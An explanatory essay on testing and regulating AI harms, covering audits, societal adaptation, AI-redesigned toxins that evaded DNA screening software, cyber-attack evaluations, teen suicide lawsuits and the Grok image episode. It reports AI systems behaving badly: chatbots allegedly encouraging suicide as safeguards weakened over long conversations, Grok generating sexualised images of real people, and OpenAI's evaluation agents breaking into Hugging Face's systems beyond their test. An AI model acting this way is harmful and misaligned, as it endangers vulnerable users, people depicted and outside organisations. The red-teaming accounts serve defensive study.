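Even when legislators agree on the standard of evidence, they still have to decide which harms to test for. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Fry argues that this can reproduce inequality. The Act doesn't show how the probability or impact of harm was estimated for each category, and for new and very general models both may be unknowable. Fry concludes that the categories partly reflect judgements about whose interests matter, and that these judgements are likely to disadvantage people with little influence.

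The Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical and safety uses. At a border, similar software can count as high-risk and is legal if it meets the requirements. The difference may reflect political influence, since office workers and pupils have unions, parents and votes, while asylum seekers usually have none of these. There may also be other reasons, such as security. Fry doesn't measure how the categories affect different groups, but there was little to measure because most of the high-risk rules weren't yet in force.

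Replacing the categories wouldn't remove these judgements, because someone has to decide where inspectors spend their time. A law with no categories would leave that decision to officials or to the people who complain the most. Legislators could still publish their reasons for each placement and consult the people affected, as Amsterdam did with its council of benefit recipients.

*How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security News Wire, proposes that legislators start instead with the interests that law already protects and AI can threaten, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and then work out what each organisation involved has to do. One of its examples is a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after heavy use of a Character.ai chatbot. In January 2026, Google and Character.ai agreed to settle a lawsuit over the case. A law designed to protect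 users' safety and autonomy applies however much computation went into the model. Laws on a single technology, such as companion chatbots or fake intimate images, can fail to cover a new product that threatens the same interest.

A law that starts from people's interests is better for identifying who has a claim than for deciding what to measure. "Equality" could mean the same selection rate for each group, as in New York's impact ratio, or the same rate of mistaken investigations, as in Amsterdam, and a tool can satisfy one and fail the other. Someone would still have to turn those interests into numerical tests. Such a law could sensibly be added to the existing rules, with computation thresholds for catastrophic risk and a broader set of duties for everything else.

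### Whether auditors are independent and competent

Audits are meant to fix the problem of companies evaluating their own work, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois has some protections against this conflict of interest. An earlier version of the state's bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. It also requires the auditor to have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

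These protections don't remove an auditor's incentive to please clients who might hire it again. Suppose an audit firm's only clients are four large developers, each paying it $2 million a year. If it writes a harsh report on one, that client may switch to a gentler competitor, taking a quarter of the firm's income, and the other three may become reluctant to rehire it. The firm has this incentive even if no payment depends on an audit's result. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they have far more potential clients than auditors of frontier AI developers do.

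Access is another difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts, found that outside evaluators without an existing relationship to a company had trouble getting access to its models. Companies could also choose which tests to run. Illinois improves on this by giving auditors a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. But the Illinois General Assembly's text also lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read the material on the premises, which protects trade secrets but makes complicated evidence harder to check.

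There may not be enough competent auditors. Illinois requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these were developed mainly for work such as auditing company accounts. Cooley points out that an AI auditor has to evaluate complex judgements about catastrophic risk and whether mitigations work. The people who can do this often work for the developers, or may soon. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread expertise but also show how small the field is.

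The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests that clients review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications out of court. This is normal legal advice, but it means that an auditor may receive documents that lawyers have already checked with a future lawsuit in mind.

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One Californian proposal, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Private bodies could hire experts faster than a government agency can. But if developers can choose among certifiers, they have a reason to pick the most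 lenient one, and the legal protection would make a lenient certificate more valuable.

Ho and colleagues name independence and resources as the central problems for any legal duty to evaluate. An auditor who depends on the developer for money is not very independent, but one who refuses that money may be unable to afford the work. A state agency could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. Illinois could do this by extending the fee it already charges large developers to cover the cost of running its act. The agency would also need a few staff who understand the models well enough to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

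## How society reduces harm outside the AI system

Even an auditor with full access can examine only the developers that the law covers. A criminal can use a model from a company in another country, or one he downloaded years ago. Some measures work whichever model he uses, because they protect the target without changing the AI. Email filters, backup power for hospitals and checks on orders for synthetic DNA are examples of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. They compare it with adaptation to climate change, which received an estimated 27% of climate finance, while most of the rest went to cutting emissions.

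### Why measures on the model weaken as capability spreads

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, according to another estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3.

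A law that applied to every model above a fixed level of ability would cover more developers each year, including smaller ones and eventually perhaps private individuals. Enforcing it would mean watching what people do on their own computers. Limiting the law to the most capable models of the day would keep it manageable, but it would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as better ones appeared.

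Safeguards inside the model have their own weaknesses. Some developers leave them out. The French company Mistral did this with certain models so that users could develop their own moderation. A small team with a copy of a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Models can also leak online, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

Users can also make up for a weaker model with extra computation. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

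Some harms would not show up in any test of a single model. If thousands of offices use the same model to check invoices, for example, one subtle flaw could affect all of them in the same week. An office can protect itself by having people check a sample of invoices, even if the developer hasn't found the flaw.

Safeguards are still useful, because a refusal may be enough to stop an impatient criminal and requires no effort from the potential victim. But safeguards also block legitimate work. A model that won't discuss virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists. If hospitals and laboratories have good defences, developers don't need to restrict their models as much.

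### What evaluation can give defenders

A hospital's security manager needs to know what kind of attack to expect, when the people who might attack her hospital will be able to carry it out, and which of her current defences would fail. Knowing that a model scored 90% on a hacking benchmark is of little use to her.

Developers' capability tests mainly help predict what kind of attack to expect. Estimating when it might come requires repeating those tests on cheaper and downloadable models, which attackers can use without a company monitoring them. Finding out which defences are weak requires a different evaluation, in which testers use AI to attack a defence and measure how well it holds.

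Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 phishing emails a month and its filter stops 95% of them, so 500 reach the staff. A tester then tries the filter on AI-written phishing emails and finds that it stops only 60%. If criminals switched to AI-written emails, 4,000 would reach the staff each month. The manager now knows that she needs a better filter, or a rule that limits the damage when somebody clicks. She could not have learned this from the model's benchmark score, which doesn't measure how well the hospital's filter works.

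Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. Their proposed responses to AI-assisted election manipulation include public awareness campaigns, labels that show where a video came from and, in extreme cases, a new election. They don't claim that any of these works well, so the effects still have to be measured.

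The cycle can be very slow. Societies took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Governments can start earlier if they have a credible forecast. For example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work to protect infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread.

### Measuring a society's capacity

The same model can do much more damage in one country than in another. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this difference with three groups of indicators.

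Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity is the ability to respond immediately after a shock, which depends on resources such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that make harm less likely or less severe, such as security standards for power stations or a programme to train more security specialists. An assessor can fill in the indicators from public statistics, or ask officials and outside experts to complete a questionnaire.

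Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia for two kinds of risk. The table gives some of what they found.

| | Chemical and biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 | Attacks on 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Full marks for real-time disease surveillance, but only two of six surveyed Queensland hospitals had recently trained for such attacks | 1.8 million software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
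| Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 |

Some of these indicators are weak. The number of developers on GitHub is a poor measure of how quickly Australia could restore a hospital's network, because most of them are not security specialists. One indicator, on emergency planning, is a B- that Anthropic's Claude apparently gave Australia against a NATO standard. Indicators can also conflict. Australia is in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, but 85% of its government bodies fell short of the country's own requirements.

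Gandhi and colleagues didn't calculate an overall score. They say they couldn't tell whether Australia's results were good enough, because they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable assessments of other countries. They still identified gaps that seem worth closing in medical stockpiles, DNA screening and government cybersecurity, among other areas.

The framework has no formula for combining the indicators with capability test results, so Gandhi and colleagues suggest using judgement. A model with some hacking ability might get lower priority in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks, while low resilience might justify more tests or stricter refusals.

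Suppose a new model leads to 1,000 attempted break-ins a year in each of two countries. In one, 2% succeed and the average loss is $50,000, so the expected harm is $1 million. In the other, where firms repair flaws slowly and have nobody to call for help after a break-in, 10% succeed and the average loss is $200,000, so the expected harm is $20 million. The model's capability result is the same in both countries, so estimating the harm would also require social indicators that predict the success rates and losses. Nobody has yet shown that the number of hospital beds or GitHub accounts can do this.

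The framework also doesn't yet cover loss of control over AI, because measures of a society's readiness for it are too undeveloped. And a national score is less useful when harm crosses borders. A developer that releases a model worldwide can't rely on Australia's hospitals to contain an outbreak that starts elsewhere.

### Testing the checks on DNA orders

Someone who designs a protein on a computer still needs DNA that codes for it, and usually orders the DNA from a specialist company. Many of these companies use software to screen orders for similarities to known toxins and parts of dangerous viruses. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft set out to test whether someone could use AI to get around this check.

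AI design tools can change a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted structure. Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that the research team wanted to know whether toxins redesigned this way could escape detection software, and whether the team could work quietly with the people responsible for that software to repair it.

Researchers generated 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins, mostly toxins, and sent them to four developers of screening software, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

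#### Detection before and after the repair

The DNA screening software flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. After most of the developers updated their software, the average detection rate was 72%. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of the update, because the 23% is for a single tool and the 72% is an average.

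The project's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives a higher figure. The updated tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions had rated more likely to work. These variants matter most because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless even if the software misses it.

Natalio Krasnogor, a professor at Newcastle University, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the variants may be impossible to make in useful amounts. The 3% figure therefore isn't the chance that an attack would succeed.

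James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who co-wrote the study, told a briefing that "close to zero" people have attempted to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. He is probably right about companies that check their orders, but a company that doesn't check would have no way of noticing an attempt. The update may therefore have prevented very little harm so far. It mainly protects against a future in which more people can do this kind of work.

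#### What the repair leaves open

Better screening software helps only where companies use it. Screening is voluntary, some DNA suppliers don't do it, and some laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site. AIChE reports that American guidance encourages the makers of these machines to check their customers too. A legal requirement to screen would probably close more of the gap in screening than raising the software's detection rate from 97% to 99%.

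The repair may also be temporary. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported a harder test of the updated software and concluded that it works against widely used design tools. They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins which suggests that those tools may not be good enough to disguise a protein while keeping it working. But if future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, the existing software will fail.

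The replacement would have to predict what a protein does, or consider the customer and the rest of the order, and no such system is ready to use. Several of the study's authors work for companies that make or use screening software, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the field has few people to do it. IFP, an American think tank, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security.

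#### How the team disclosed the flaw

Publishing the finding immediately would have exposed an unrepaired weakness to attackers. The team instead followed a procedure from cybersecurity, where researchers commonly report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before the flaw is made public. They contacted an industry consortium and American biosecurity officials, then worked in confidence with the software developers. Within ten months they had a repair ready to distribute to DNA companies worldwide.

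In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, who worked on the repair, says one difficulty was deciding whom he and his colleagues could safely tell. They reasoned that experts who could reproduce the experiment within hours were close enough to the problem to be told. When the journal *Science* published the study in October 2025, the most sensitive data stayed with IBBIS, an independent biosecurity organisation that considers applications from researchers who want to see it.

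Having IBBIS review applicants for access let outside scientists check the work without giving everyone the designs. This approach depended on IBBIS judging applicants well and on the industry being small enough for the team to reach most of the important companies, whereas a flaw in software on millions of office computers is much harder to repair quietly.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the speed of repair

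In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw can also help fix it. Defenders who get the best models while attackers have to use older ones may be able to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first, an approach similar to one Bernardi and colleagues had recommended two years earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute later recorded 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If the true success rate had been 45% both times, a gap of at least this size would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

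If every step of an attack were equally difficult and the model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to complete 30% of the attacks, and 98.4% to complete 60%. In real attacks, some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry a step, but the calculation shows how a small improvement at each step can double the number of completed attacks. Similarly, defenders could halve the number that succeed by adding one obstacle that stops half of all attempts.

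The result is evidence that a model can link many steps, but it doesn't show the hospital's security manager how well the model would do against her network while her staff watch for intruders.

Who gets early access to a model affects how much good that access does. A company that makes widely used software can repair a flaw once and send the repair to all its customers. A hospital with the same access might find the flaw but would have to wait for its supplier to repair it. Smaller organisations can therefore benefit without having the model themselves, if suppliers act quickly and the organisations install the repairs.

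The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, reviewed how firms were preparing for AI with advanced cyber abilities. It found that AI was speeding up the discovery of security flaws and that many firms couldn't respond fast enough, according to a law firm's September 2026 summary on Mondaq.

Suppose a bank's engineers can repair 40 security flaws a month and ordinary testing finds 30, so they keep up. A new AI model then finds 100 a month, and the backlog grows by 60 each month. After four months, the bank has 240 known, unrepaired flaws. It isn't less secure than before, since the flaws already existed, but an even better model would only lengthen the list. The bank needs more engineers or faster approval for changes to its systems.

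The bank could also choose its repairs better by prioritizing those that would block a route to customers' accounts, even if some of the flaws look trivial by themselves. Firms told the regulator that AI models produce many plausible findings that are difficult to rank. Engineers normally start with the flaws rated most severe, but a model can combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

The regulator found that the benefit depended more on a firm's controls and human oversight than on which model it used. This suggests that a programme like Anthropic's should count repairs on computers in use, because a long list of discoveries could make it look successful while most customers were still exposed.

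### Calculating warning time

Early access helps only if the defence is ready before attackers catch up. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

warning time = months until open models catch up − months the defence needs

Anyone can download an open model, so its developer can't cut off a criminal who uses it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models generally lag about four months behind the leading models. The AI Security Institute estimates that they lag four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

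The table compares two defences. The one month for an ordinary software update is an assumption about a well-run firm. The ten months is how long the DNA-screening project took, which is an example of a repair that many organisations have to coordinate.

| Defence | Months needed | Warning time with a 4-month lag | Warning time with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install an available software update | 1 | 3 months | 6 months |
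| Coordinate a repair across an industry | 10 | −6 months | −3 months |

The software update would be ready well within the lag. The coordinated repair would not be ready in time even with the longer lag, so attackers would have the ability for three to six months before the defence was in place. A defence that needed five months would be a month late if the lag were four months and two months early if it were seven, so whether it would be ready in time depends on which estimate is right.

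The actual DNA case was worse than the table suggests, because the design tools were already open when Horvitz and Wittmann began. The lag was zero and the warning time was minus ten months. The most likely reason this did no known harm is that making a working toxin is difficult and very few people try. Far more people attempt cybercrime, so the same delay would be more dangerous there.

A defence with a negative number can still be useful, but people need a temporary measure until it is ready, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet. They can also try to raise the number. If a developer gives defenders access three months before it releases a model generally, and competitors need the release to start catching up, the defenders gain three months. Preparing in advance shortens the time the defence takes. The next repair to DNA screening should take less than ten months,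 because the companies and researchers now know each other and have a procedure.

The formula can understate the risk. Attackers may steal the leading model or get around its safeguards before open models catch up. Defenders may also start late because they receive capability test results weeks after the developer does. However, an open model that matches a benchmark score may still be worse at real attacks. The estimate is much more useful for deciding which defences to start now than for predicting the month of an attack.

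### Who pays, and what adaptation might excuse

A hospital that buys a better email filter is paying to reduce a danger it did nothing to create, while the developer keeps the income from the model. This seems unfair, and it weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. Hospitals in poor countries may be unable to pay.

Many defences are worth having even without AI. Backup power keeps a hospital open after a storm as well as after a cyberattack, and installing software updates promptly also stops attackers who don't use AI. The public also gets some benefits from AI that it would lose under tighter restrictions. But the people who benefit are often not the ones who pay, and someone still has to bear the extra cost that AI creates.

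Making developers liable would be the most direct way to charge them for the harm. Liability is hard to assign when nobody knows whose model was involved, which is the case in more than a third of incidents recorded since 2023. A levy on large developers avoids this problem because it doesn't require a victim to trace each attack. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of supervision, and a similar fee could pay for security at public hospitals. Most developers of small open models would not have to pay it, though, so taxpayers would probably still have to contribute.

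Adapting to AI can cause harm as well as cost money. A campaign that teaches people to distrust videos may protect them from fakes, but it can also help a politician dismiss a genuine recording. Researchers call this danger the liar's dividend. Bernardi and colleagues mention it as an effect of synthetic media, but adaptation can make it worse.

The other main objection is that developers may use society's defences as an excuse to release models carelessly. The capacity framework makes this possible because a model's risk can be given lower priority when resilience is high. A developer could cite Australia's top-tier cybersecurity ranking and omit that 85% of government bodies missed their targets.

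Bernardi and colleagues intend adaptation to complement measures applied to the model, and they also ask companies to release models in stages so that society has time to prepare. Refusing to prepare would do little to discipline careless developers, because most of the damage would fall on people who had no part in the release. In the DNA case, the design tools were already public, so it was too late to prevent their release.

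These replies justify adaptation, but a developer could still misuse the argument. A stricter rule would help by letting developers count a defence in their favour only if it already exists, an independent tester has shown that it works against the model in question, and it covers the places where people will use the model. A promise to train hospital staff next year would not count.

Adaptation can do little about some dangers, even with a strict rule in place. One remedy Bernardi and colleagues propose for losing control to AI decision-makers is for government agencies to remove harmful systems from power, which assumes that the agencies still can. Where a failure could be irreversible, measures have to be in place before release, and sometimes before training.

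## How harms found in use lead to new tests and rules

Developers and officials often learn of a harm only after a product has reached the public, from a complaint, a lawsuit or a news report. They can then write a test or a rule that might prevent similar harms.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, and she falls ill. She or her doctor has to report it. Someone then has to get the record of the conversation and work out whether the model, the pharmacy's instructions to it or the customer's misreading caused the overdose. If the model caused it, its developer can write a test with several hundred questions about doses and retrain the model until it passes. A regulator can require other companies to run the same test. Finally, someone has to check whether fewer customers now take the wrong dose.

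Any of these steps can fail. The customer may blame herself and tell nobody. The pharmacy may have deleted the conversation, or may release it only under a court order. Even with the full record, a doctor may not be able to tell whether the customer would have taken the wrong dose anyway. The developer may test only the medicine in the complaint and miss the same mistake with others. The final check is easy to skip because nobody counted overdoses before the repair, and a company that has announced a fix gains little by looking for evidence that it failed.

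### The lawsuits over two teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after heavy use of a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. In January 2026 the two companies and Character.AI's founders agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they settled four other cases. The federal court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

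Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. Families have good reasons to settle, including compensation and an end to years of litigation. But a trial could have made the companies' internal tests and messages public, and other developers and legislators could have learned from them.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on suicide, and their lawyers say OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

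OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*.

On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might mention a hotline when someone first talks about suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its training. OpenAI also admitted that its blocking software had let some content through because it underestimated how serious the content was.

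OpenAI made these admissions about the product in general, without conceding that either failure had happened to Raine. But if safeguards can weaken in this way, the same record could contain both a hundred referrals to help and a dangerous answer, so OpenAI's main defence and the family's main allegation could both be true.

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. OpenAI began letting parents limit a teenager's use of ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects possible distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model that it says applies safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

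Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the account and the teenager agrees to link it, so they are least likely to help teenagers who hide their use. In January 2026 OpenAI also began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. These estimates can protect teenagers whose parents haven't set up controls, but they will miss some children and wrongly restrict some adults.

### OpenAI's estimates and new tests

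OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI said in the same month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these groups would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, respectively.

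These are estimates of distress among users, not of harm done by ChatGPT, but they show that a small change in the model's behaviour could affect many people in distress.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. If 1,500 in a million conversations show suicidal intent, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 1,350 real cases and about 4,990 false ones. Only about one flagged conversation in five would be real, so counting flags would overestimate the rate by a factor of four.

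OpenAI therefore also tests its models on hard conversations before release. In more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders rated 91% of answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 acceptable, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians who reviewed answers in such conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also created a set of long conversations in which failure was especially likely, and estimates that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in them.

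OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. For ordinary use, OpenAI gives only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in answers that break its guidelines on self-harm. Without the starting rate, outsiders can't work out how many such answers remain.

OpenAI also wrote the guidelines and ran the grading. Its clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so a score above 90% measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guidelines more than whether experts would approve.

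OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models, which may be the most lasting change. No comparable test had stopped the flattering GPT-4o update that April. A future model that gets worse in these areas should now score visibly worse.

### California's law and the later lawsuits

Garcia supported California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. The act covers companion chatbots, which it defines roughly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish and follow a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation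 can sue.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This number could rise because more users are in distress or because the software has got better at detecting distress, so it won't show by itself whether the law has reduced harm.

A lawsuit over a later death raises doubts about whether the new safeguards are enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, more than six months after OpenAI's update. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's allegation that, over three months, ChatGPT went from answering his questions about Stoic philosophy to reinforcing dark ideas about life and death. Twenty-three days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and his family says it alerted nobody.

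None of this has been proved, and we can't tell from one death whether deaths have become more or less common. But if the account is accurate, it describes a danger that OpenAI's long-conversation test may not cover. That test includes conversations in which a user asks for self-harm instructions. Detecting a gradual change of outlook over many separate conversations would require a different test, perhaps one that simulates months of use and examines the direction of the whole exchange.

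Courts in California are handling many of these cases together. *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, explains that the cases share questions of law and fact. They include the Raines' lawsuit, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Coordination could help with attribution, because lawyers can look for the same pattern of replies in different people's conversations. In August 2026 the judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared that December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

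Eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly claim OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety. This partly avoids the problem of attribution, because a state can try to show that OpenAI's public statements didn't match what it knew, whereas a family has to show that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. Internal test results would be good evidence of such a mismatch.

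Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight, according to Mondaq. If the court agreed, a case about harm to children would produce a rule about model development in general.

### Sexualised images of real people

Fake sexual images of real people do clear harm, even when nobody can trace their source. In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover such fakes in 2019, but the United States did not get a federal law until May 2025. That law, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

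Atherton lists two alleged cases under the act. In one, a New Jersey man is accused of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. The act can be used to punish him and get the albums taken down, but it doesn't require the maker of the image generator to test or change anything.

#### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

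The group examined 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and scaled up the results. Its figure for children implies about 100 such images in the sample. Even if the group classified every image correctly, chance could move a count of that size up or down by about 20, so the total could reasonably be anywhere from 18,000 to 28,000. The 3 million figure also doesn't separate edited photographs of real people from images that Grok invented, so it isn't a count of victims.

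X first limited the function to paying users, and in mid-January said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations that month. Atherton lists two later cases. At the end of January, Grok reportedly generated images when users asked it to uncover redacted photographs of women and children, and in April a Pennsylvania man allegedly used it to create child sexual abuse material. These cases show that the repair was incomplete or that users found other ways to misuse Grok, but they don't show how much misuse remained.

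xAI failed to prevent Grok from undressing adults in photographs, though it could legally have tested for this with pictures of consenting adults. Anyone at the company could have run the test in an afternoon.

#### The EU ban

The EU had begun revising its AI Act before the Grok episode, and the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on such tools. EU governments added one to their negotiating position in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The timing suggests that the Grok episode influenced them. The governments reached a political agreement with the European Parliament in May.

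Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A system can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards against this, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban therefore depends on testing whether the safeguards work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's draft guidelines on applying the ban were open for comment until January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

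*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten leading "nudification" sites were still online on the day the EU's ban took effect. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament, who wanted quicker enforcement, commissioned the research, but anyone can easily check whether a site is online.

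The result shows that companies didn't comply voluntarily. It is weak evidence of what the ban can achieve, because authorities had no time to act. The one site that appeared to have closed was subject to Estonian law, and operators outside Europe may be much harder to reach. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep these tools off their services. App stores and search engines are easier to regulate than those operators, and many users would not find the tools without them.

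A better check would be to compare EU visits a year later with the 6 million from October 2026. The comparison could still mislead if users disguised their location or switched to models on their own computers, so researchers would also have to ask schools and victims' organisations whether they were seeing fewer cases.

#### Why testing for child abuse material was unlawful

British law kept testers from checking whether AI models would produce child sexual abuse material. Making an indecent image of a child is a serious crime in Britain, even if a computer generates it and no real child is involved, as long as it looks like a photograph. A tester who asked a model for such an image risked committing that crime if the model complied. The existing exceptions were mainly for criminal investigations and did not clearly cover routine product testing.

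Developers had to use indirect checks, such as searching the training data for known abuse images. In 2023 David Thiel at Stanford found that a large public dataset used to train image generators contained links to more than 1,000 such images. Removing them makes a model less dangerous but doesn't prove that it can't produce new ones.

In November 2025 the British government announced a change that would let it authorise developers and child-protection organisations to run the direct test under strict conditions. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

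The change permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer can still avoid a bad result by not testing. The NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory. Authorised tests would also expose staff to disturbing images and create material that must not leak, which is a reason to allow only a few well-run organisations to carry them out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

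In July 2026 an evaluation caused harm when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI's agents as the source. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

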